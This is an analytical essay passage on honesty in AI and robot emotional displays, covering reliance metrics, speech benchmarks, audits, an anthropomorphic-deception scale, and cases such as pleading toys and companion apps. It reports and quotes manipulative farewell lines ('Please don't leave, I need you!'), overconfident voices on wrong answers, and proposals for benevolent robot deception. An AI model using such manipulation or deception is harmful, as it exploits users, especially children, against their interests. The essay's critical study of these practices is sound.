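A d′ of 0 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. The warm voice reduces d′ by almost half.

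The general willingness to accept advice is the bias, c:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to study how people take advice from AI. The measure c is negative when people tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it. In the bus example, c falls from −0.41 to −1.21.

We can use the two measures to separate the causes of the extra mistakes. If the warm voice had only made people more willing to follow advice, with d′ still at 1.32, people who followed 66 pieces of right advice would also have followed about 18 wrong ones. They actually followed 24. So about 6 of the 12 extra mistakes come from greater willingness to follow advice, and about 6 from being worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis because accuracy and agreement with the AI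 can hide a change in how much evidence people want before they say yes.

A lower d′ doesn't always mean worse decisions. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the warm voice would help, because there would be few wrong recommendations to follow. It would help at any accuracy above about 82%, if following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice. A company with an accurate assistant could reasonably point this out, but its customers would still be worse at noticing the remaining errors, which might include one about a tablet.

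The example also has too few decisions to prove much about sensitivity. With 100 decisions for each voice, the fall of 0.58 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.46, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall of that size 80% of the time would take about five times as many decisions, and more if each person makes several, since one person's decisions tend to be similar.

If somebody follows every piece of correct advice, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, and does the same for false alarms. In the bus example, this changes the two values of d′ only slightly, to 1.29 and 0.72.

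### Asking for a first answer

People who follow correct advice aren't always relying on it. A woman who already knows that the number 9 bus is faster will take it whatever the assistant says, and researchers who simply count how often people follow correct advice would credit her with good judgment about the assistant. They can avoid this by asking people for an answer both before and after the advice.

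Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice, and 20 of them used this two-step method. It makes two more precise measures possible:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

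Ten of the 22 experiments used the first measure and nine used the second. Raees and Papangelis also warn that high trust is weak evidence about either, since people can trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews, and their results give an idea of realistic values. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and they had been right. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, with a clear tendency to reject advice.

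People in those datasets would often have done better by following advice more often, so a persuasive voice might have helped them. An evaluator should object to a warm voice if it makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, but an increase in compliance doesn't show that it does.

Trust ratings can't replace these measures, because a voice's effect on trust can differ from its effect on behavior. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a survey of research on voices finding that people usually like humanlike voices more and often trust them more, but that the evidence on persuasion is inconsistent. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) gave people uncertain forecasts as charts, with text or with synthetic speech. The versions that relied mainly on speech led to riskier decisions, although people didn't rate them as more trustworthy.

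### What current benchmarks score

Researchers published many benchmarks for expressive speech in 2025 and 2026. Most of them score whether a voice suits something outside the system, such as an instruction, a text or the user's mood.

The simplest thing to measure is whether a system follows an instruction about how to sound. In *WavBench* (2026), an AI judge listens to a reply and rates from 1 to 10 how closely its emotion matches a label. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests more than a hundred vocal features with about a thousand spoken requests in English and Chinese. In one task the system says a sentence in a particular manner, in another it changes partway through from happy to sad, and in a third it has to work out a suitable manner from the way the user speaks. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, compares each recording with one from a baseline system. Google's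 Gemini Audio came first in English and third in Chinese, so any bias towards Google's models wasn't enough to put it first in both languages.

Other researchers score emotional appropriateness, which *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) defines as how well the tone of voice matches the emotional content of the utterance. By that definition, an assistant that says "I missed you" should sound tender, and a flat delivery would score lower even if the assistant had not missed anyone.

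Benchmarks based on the user's mood come closer to a state test, because the reply should vary with something real. *ParaS2S* (2025) uses sentences such as "I just bumped into my ex", spoken once with surprise and once with sadness. The system has to respond differently to the two versions, even though the words are the same. *HumDial-EIBench* (2026) includes a score from 1 to 5 for "vocal empathy and congruence", which covers whether the voice shows warmth that fits the emotional context. A good score on either benchmark means that the voice tracks the user's feelings, or seems to, but it doesn't show whether the system has any concern for the user.

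Sometimes a system's voice doesn't track even the user's feelings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared how 15 voice systems responded to recordings of users and to transcripts of the same words. Ten systems responded better to the transcripts in one set of scenarios, and ten responded better to the recordings in another. Only a few, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, responded better to the recordings in both sets. When one of the other systems replies sympathetically, it may be responding more to a word like "funeral" than to the caller's shaking voice.

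*Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test for speech, which a system passes when people take it for a human. An honest machine could fail this test on purpose. A high pass rate, which a company might advertise, means that the system's voice often leads people to believe falsely that it is human.

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately limited AnthroBench, the best-developed benchmark for anthropomorphic behaviour, to what a system writes, so an assistant's tone of voice can't affect its score. The benchmark counts 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have a body, describing feelings and building a relationship with the user. A language model plays the user in 960 conversations of five turns each, and three other models judge the replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so tests of single sentences would miss many of them.

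None of these scores depends on the state of the speaking system, so an assistant could score very well by faking every emotion on cue. Researchers could fix this, at least for uncertainty, by borrowing the paired design of *ParaS2S*. They would have a system give the same short answer to two questions, one it knows the answer to and one where it is guessing, then ask listeners whether they can hear the difference.

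Measuring the honesty of a nonverbal signal would probably require human listeners. Ayllon and colleagues, who work for the voice company Hume AI, compared AI judges with people. On expressive speech, the average correlation between the two was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when the researchers left out tasks where the text or instructions revealed the emotion. The AI judges were apparently good at confirming an emotion when they had those clues, and much worse at recognizing it from the voice alone.

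### An audit with all three tests

An outside evaluator could audit a companion robot or a voice assistant in this order:

1. List every display, including the ones that nobody designed. Holthaus and colleagues offer a worksheet for this. It breaks a robot's behaviour into actions and asks what each might signal, so that pauses and motor noise get the same attention as a smile.
2. Ask a group of typical users what each display means to them. Their answers determine which states to check.
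3. Compare the displays with those states in logs from ordinary use, and calculate likelihood ratios and calibration errors.
4. Give a new group of people the product either with the display or with a neutral version, chosen at random. Ask them belief probes, then have them answer questions before and after a mixture of right and wrong advice.

The belief probes largely determine how many people the audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, each group needs roughly

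n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

where p is the average of the two proportions. Detecting a rise in false beliefs from 15% to 25% takes 256 people in each group, or 512 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants $20 an hour. At that rate, half an hour from each person would cost about $5,100, which is little for a company that makes voice assistants and can test them online. A robot that people have to meet in person is another matter. The same sessions would occupy one robot for 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, and someone would have to supervise it.

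Those figures cover one display and one kind of user. Children and people with dementia may draw different conclusions from the same slump, so each group would need its own sample, and people with dementia might be unable to answer the questions. The evaluator would have to repeat the test after some months to find out what happens once the novelty wears off.

An evaluator shouldn't tell a real patient to take the wrong tablet to test whether a kind voice persuades him. The test can use imaginary patients or bus routes instead, but people may be more careless when nothing is at stake. Raees and Papangelis found the same weakness in existing research. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 relied on novices and seven used a simulated AI.

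A company could also game the audit, most easily by creating a variable called "sadness" that switches on whenever the sad animation plays. The likelihood ratio would then be infinite but meaningless. The evaluator can guard against this by requiring that the variable affect something besides the display, as Kismet's emotions affected its movements, and by choosing which state to test based on users' answers instead of the company's labels.

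A company could game any single score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. A company could lower the equivalent figure for a voice by making it hesitate over almost everything. Measuring calibration error would reveal this if most of the answers were right. In the reliance test, a company could supply an irritating "neutral" voice for comparison, or wrong advice so implausible that nobody would follow it in any tone. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose the neutral voice and take the wrong advice from mistakes the product has actually made.

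Developers can also train a system on the test. Ayllon and colleagues found signs of this in most of the 11 speech recognition models they checked. When they silenced a name or number in a well-known set of recordings, some models transcribed the missing word anyway. An expressive voice could likewise learn to sound doubtful about a published list of hard questions and overconfident about everything else. New questions for each audit would help, as would recordings from customers who agreed to share them. Those recordings would also show whether the company had changed the voice after it passed.

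## Which rule would separate honest displays from dishonest ones?

An audit can show that a robot's slump corresponds to nothing inside it, or that half its owners misread it. A company or regulator still has to decide whether the slump is acceptable, and for that they need a rule. The main proposals come down to four:

- The tracking rule: a display must vary with a state of the system, and that state must also affect something else the system does.
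- The feelings rule: a display must not lead its usual audience to believe that the system has a feeling, unless the company has good grounds for thinking that it does.
- The harm rule: a display is wrong only if it foreseeably harms people, or gets them to act against their own interests for someone else's benefit.
- The humanness rule: a system may claim to be only as human as its use justifies, and its users must have agreed to this.

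Kismet's fearful face satisfies the tracking rule because the numbers that produce it also make the robot turn away. Turkle's objection to simulated love supports the feelings rule, and the Sharkeys' focus on consequences suggests the harm rule. The humanness rule is newer and depends on a scale.

### A scale of claimed humanness

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) propose a scale of anthropomorphic deception in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They call it a preliminary draft and intend it to make designers reflect, so using it as a rule goes beyond their proposal.

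The scale measures what a system claims about itself, not what people read into it. An owner who gives her robot vacuum cleaner a name is anthropomorphising a machine that has claimed nothing. If the machine says "I love to vacuum!", it is making a claim. Babel and colleagues distinguish three properties that a system can claim:

- Humanlikeness means resembling a person closely enough, in looks or behaviour, to trigger anthropomorphism.
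- Agency means acting independently towards a goal.
- Selfhood means having a lasting identity and mental states of one's own, such as emotions and empathy.

Each property requires the one before it. A system can't claim to have feelings that last, for example, without claiming to be an "I" that acts. This produces four levels:

| Level | What the system claims | Uses that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
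| 0: no deception | None of the three properties | Vacuum cleaners, delivery robots, search and rescue robots, drones |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | Most applications, such as looking up information and routine services |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correcting people who read more into it | Exercise and nutrition coaches, educational tools for children |
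| 3: explicit | All three properties, including feelings | Rare life-or-death cases, such as preventing a suicide or persuading a patient to continue chemotherapy |

A Level 2 coach might say "I believe in you! Keep going!" A Level 3 robot might tell a patient that it will be very upset if he doesn't take his medication. At every level, Babel and colleagues want users or their guardians to give informed consent. They suggest a conversation that covers the system's goals, methods and risks, with examples, because few people read user agreements.

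They also apply the scale to earlier experiments. In one, a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. Its claim that its computer vision system had counted them was at about Level 1. Its appeal "it would make me happy if you used my guess" approached Level 3 and was significantly more influential.

### Objections to the scale

The levels measure how much a system claims, which is a poor guide to how much the claim matters. Babel and colleagues put a cleaning robot at Level 3 because it asked people to leave the kitchen and joked that it would like to party with them afterwards. They put the companion app Replika at the same level for telling users that it loves and misses them. A lonely person may well believe that Replika loves them, while hardly anyone will believe that the robot wants to party.

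The framework is also inconsistent about whether machines can have feelings. Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about AI sentience, but they call Level 3 an explicit deception because machines can't currently have emotions or intentions. They could fix this by saying instead that companies have no good grounds for claiming that machines have them, which would be enough to require a justification.

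The Sharkeys doubt that a robot would be much use if it kept reminding people that it was a machine. Babel and colleagues reply that this depends on the job. A scheduling assistant works just as well if it is candid, but a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might need Level 2. Another problem is that a single correction can lower a system's level. The vacuum cleaner returns to Level 1 if it adds that it is only a robot and can't really love things. But people respond to displays from machines they know to be machines, so the correction may not make the robot any less persuasive.

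The framework is hardest to apply to signals without words, because nearly all its examples are sentences. Babel and colleagues write that even a silent robot claims humanlikeness if it moves in a way that communicates emotion. They also treat emotion as part of selfhood, so a robot's slump could belong at Level 1 or Level 3. Level 3 seems right, because slumping can convey sadness as clearly as the words "I'm sad". A robot seal doesn't fit the scale well, because it resembles an animal.

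Finally, consent is hardest to get in the cases where the framework is most permissive. A person standing on a ledge can't discuss a robot's methods with it before it uses them. A chemotherapy patient could agree in advance, but he would then know that the robot's distress was an act. The act might still help him, since Paro's heartbeat comforted people who knew it was artificial.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a company can meet the Act's duty to disclose with a simple notice. Babel and colleagues suggest that Level 3 systems may already break the Act, but that claim is too broad.

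### Five cases

The rules disagree about some ordinary products:

| Case | Tracking rule | Feelings rule | Harm rule | Humanness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant sounds sure when its model is unsure | Forbids | Allows | Forbids if mistakes are costly | Allows, with reminders that it is a machine |
| A service line sounds sorry | Allows if the problem it detects also changes what it does | Forbids if callers hear real regret | Allows unless callers lose by it | Forbids without a reminder that it is a machine |
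| A delivery robot cries out when kicked | Allows if the robot also stops or calls for help | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| A robot seal coos at a person with dementia | Allows if touch also affects what it does next | Forbids if the person thinks it likes them | Allows if it comforts them | Probably allows, with a guardian's consent |
| A toy sounds sad when a child leaves | Allows if the toy has a working "drive" for company | Forbids | Forbids if it pressures the child to stay | Forbids |

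### Sounding sure and sounding sorry

Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, found in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, sounded authoritative even when they gave wrong answers about science and history. The assessment didn't separate the effect of the voice from that of the wording, but a child hears both together.

Neither the feelings rule nor the humanness rule covers this problem. Certainty about a date in history isn't the kind of emotion that worries Turkle, and a toy can satisfy the humanness rule by calling itself a robot and still give a wrong answer in a confident voice. The harm rule applies only if the mistake matters, and a company can't know in advance which answers someone will act on. The tracking rule forbids the display whether or not the mistake matters, and engineers can work out from it what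 to change.

An apologetic voice is harder to judge. OpenAI says that its GPT-Realtime-2 model can sound empathetic when a user is frustrated. Companies have a reason to want such a voice. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people trusted a machine more when its feedback was apologetic than when it was indifferent.

Suppose a woman calls about a lost parcel and a synthetic voice says "I'm so sorry" in a low, slow tone. The tone gives her useful information if the system has registered a serious problem and will therefore give her case priority, but not if it uses the same tone with every caller. The harm rule would allow the tone in both cases unless it caused harm, for example by soothing her into giving up a refund she was owed.

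Under the feelings rule, whether the apology is honest depends on what callers believe. Many will hear it as a courtesy, like a shop greeter's smile, but some will hear regret. The humanness rule seems too strict here. A routine service belongs at Level 1, so the voice would have to follow its apology with a reminder that it is a machine, which would annoy callers who never thought it was human.

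### Crying out when kicked

The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes attacks on delivery robots in the United States. A man in Los Angeles crouched to look one in its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking a robot over, and the video had nearly 2.5 million views.

A robot's cry of pain might discourage people from mistreating it. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa in which people could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. Most participants also thought that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is wrong.

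Giving a robot a face may not discourage people from harming it. In her doctoral research at Temple University, Lindsay Ouellette found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them, the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn reported in 2026. A $100 reward was a stronger motive for kicking the robot than annoyance at a malfunction. The two findings are compatible if people respond more to a robot's reaction than to its eyes.

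The tracking rule and the harm rule both allow the cry. A sensor has registered a blow, and the man who stops kicking loses nothing he was entitled to. The feelings rule forbids it because it suggests pain. The humanness rule forbids it too, since Babel and colleagues put delivery robots at Level 0, and the company has a less human alternative. Starship's *Robot FAQs* says the company's delivery robots carry an alarm and that staff monitor them on their journeys. An alarm truthfully warns the attacker that someone may be watching, without suggesting that the robot is hurt.

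The company needs the cry only if an alarm deters people less well, and then it has to weigh a false impression of pain against broken robots and lost meals. Read strictly, though, Level 0 also excludes speech. The BBC's *Are we falling in love with robots?* reports that Starship's robots say "thank you" when people free them, which seems unlikely to deceive anyone.

Wieringa worries more about robots that use the same sympathy to make money. Her example is a virtual pet, like a Tamagotchi, that its owner has to pay to feed. The harm rule easily separates this pet from the delivery robot, but the feelings rule treats them alike.

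### A seal that coos

People can misunderstand a display that satisfies the tracking rule. Max, from one of the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, cheered "Yes, you like me" when Paro cooed. The rule allows the coo if the touch that triggers it also affects what Paro does next. In that case the coo accurately signals only that Paro is being stroked, but Max took it as a sign of affection.

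The feelings rule would forbid the coo for Max but allow it for a resident who sees Paro as a toy. Some people with dementia change their minds about a robot from day to day, so care staff could hardly apply this rule. The harm rule is more practical because staff can see whether Paro calms or upsets someone and can take it away if necessary.

Under the humanness rule, the seal's use as a therapeutic companion might justify Level 2 if Max's guardian consents. The guardian's consent is an imperfect protection, because a guardian or care home may also benefit when a resident is quieter.

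### A toy that doesn't want the child to go

Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels, with an expressive face on a screen. Its maker markets it for children aged 5 to 10, according to *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) by NYPIRG, a consumer group that tested several AI toys. Moneywise reports that Miko 3 told a tester it enjoyed their company and so would "feel very sad" if they left. FlowingData (2025) quotes the testers as writing that two of the toys at times discouraged them from leaving.

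The best evidence on how such farewells affect people comes from text chats. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never replied this way, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

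The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or carry on. These are the results for three of the replies:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care", with good wishes for the day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
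| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The needy reply had the smallest effect of the five manipulative replies, although people still sent four times as many messages after it as after a plain goodbye. The promise of one more thing had the largest effect, because it made people curious. That promise doesn't suggest any feeling, so the feelings rule would allow it but forbid the needy reply, which is less effective. The harm rule could cover both, since each delays people who have said they want to leave.

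Guilt didn't explain why participants stayed. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. A child who has slept beside a toy for a year might feel very guilty about leaving it, especially if its face fell and its voice shook. She also has less experience of people using guilt to get their way. The experiment tested adults with written messages, so it can't show how strongly guilt would affect a child.

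Common Sense Media points out that the business model adds to the pressure. Some toys that promise constant companionship limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment gives her parents a reason to pay. Only 22% of parents in the organisation's poll wanted an AI toy to be a companion.

The tracking rule works badly here. A company could give the toy a drive for social contact, as Breazeal did with Kismet, and let that drive influence the toy's games as well as its voice. The sad goodbye would then correspond to a real variable but put just as much pressure on the child. In another of the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. This gives companies some reason to avoid such farewells, but less reason when the user is a six-year-old,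 who is unlikely to cancel a subscription.

### Combining the rules

None of the four rules gives a sensible answer in every case. A modified combination of the tracking rule and the harm rule comes closest. If people take a display to indicate something anyone can check, such as the chance that an answer is right, the display should track that thing. If they take it to indicate a feeling, which nobody can agree on how to check, the harm rule should apply.

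This rule would forbid the overconfident assistant and the pleading toy. It would allow the delivery robot's cry, and the seal as long as it did more good than harm. Turkle would find the rule too lenient, because it would let a company sell a contented man a robot that feigned love for him, unless the humiliation he would feel on learning the truth counts as a harm.

### Hesitation that means something

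Designers can also make a display more informative instead of removing it. An assistant could say "uh" only when its model's confidence is low. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tried a version of this in text, using a prompt that let a language model use filler words only if they matched its actual confidence.

A developer could have the model answer the same question ten times and count how many answers agree, rather than use a prompt that leaves the model to judge its own confidence. If nine agree, the voice speaks normally. If only four agree, it hesitates and also slows down, because an "uh" in an otherwise brisk reply could sound like a habit. This takes about ten times as much computing, and if one model works out the answer and another speaks it, the first has to send the count to the second.

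The assistant's hesitation gives the listener a more accurate sense that the answer may be wrong, which is the belief that affects their decision. Someone might still call the hesitation a false display, since the software isn't searching for words as a person would, but that doesn't make the listener's belief about the answer less accurate. An assistant that admits doubt may, however, lose customers to one that never does.

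### Robots that give themselves away

*RoboLeaks* applies a similar idea to lying. When people lie, they may blink more, stumble over words or speak at a higher pitch. Psychologists call these involuntary signs "leakage". Esposito and colleagues propose programming these signs into robots that deceive people for their own good, so that the robot hints at the deception as it happens.

In their planned experiment, each student plays Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the help of Furhat, a robot with an animated face. One group gets accurate feedback, a second gets false praise in a calm voice, and a third gets the same false praise with signs of discomfort. To show discomfort, the robot widens its eyes, blinks 50% more often, raises its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeats itself and pauses for up to half a second. Everyone first meets the robot behaving neutrally so they can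 notice the change.

Esposito and colleagues expect the signs of discomfort to make the robot seem more human and more transparent. They also expect students to trust it more than a robot that lies without showing discomfort, but less than an honest one. The paper describes the design and predictions but reports no results.

The signs would satisfy the tracking rule perfectly, because the robot would show them only when it was lying, so people could use them to spot a false compliment. But they would break the feelings rule, because the robot would appear nervous or guilty when there were no grounds for thinking it felt that way.

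Hesitation may not be very good evidence that a robot is lying. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that signs of lying are unreliable even in people, and cite an analysis in which only higher pitch and wider pupils stood out. Hesitation also suggests uncertainty, so a student who hears "Well, uh, great guess" may think that the robot is unsure of the rules. If developers used "uh" for doubt in one product and for lies in another, people would not learn to recognize either.

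The proposal would also struggle to achieve both its aims at once. A student who notices the signs will probably discount the praise, so it won't encourage her. If she doesn't notice them, she learns nothing from them. Esposito and colleagues suggest the signs could work subconsciously, but a warning that people can't consciously use gives them little protection. If it also makes them trust a lying robot more, as the researchers predict, it could leave them worse off.

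### The case for benevolent deception

*RoboLeaks* proposes limiting deception by robots rather than banning it. It notes that people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings, that doctors and nurses sometimes use placebos, and that rescuers may play down an injury to keep a victim calm. If a robot takes over part of such a job, a strict honesty rule could make it worse at helping people.

*Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a workshop announcement for the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN, argues that white lies and deliberate errors can build trust, reduce distress and improve therapy or teaching. The organisers want such deception to respect people's autonomy and wellbeing, and they mention older people, patients and children in particular.

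The claim about trust has mixed support. *Trust in deceptive robots* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Levine and Schweitzer in which lies meant to help someone increased trust, but that research was about people. In several of the robot studies it describes, trust fell instead, for example after people discovered that a robot had lied to them in a driving simulation, or after a robot blamed a human for its own mistakes.

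In another study, a robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole and secretly evened out the number of wins. Trust rose among players who had this referee first and an honest one second, and it fell among those who had them in the opposite order. A kind lie may therefore do little damage to trust at first and more later.

It also matters who decides what counts as kind. A toy company could defend its robot's sad goodbye by saying that it keeps children learning for longer. Deception is easier to defend if the company gains nothing from it, the person would probably have agreed to it beforehand, and there is no honest way to achieve the same result. False praise for someone learning to sort pills fails the last condition, because an instructor can praise the effort and still point out the mistake.

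Nonverbal displays often let a robot reassure someone without lying. A rescue robot that finds a man trapped under a beam can tell him in a steady voice that a team is ten minutes away, instead of telling him that his leg is fine. He will probably take the calm voice to mean that someone competent is dealing with the situation, which is true if a team is coming.
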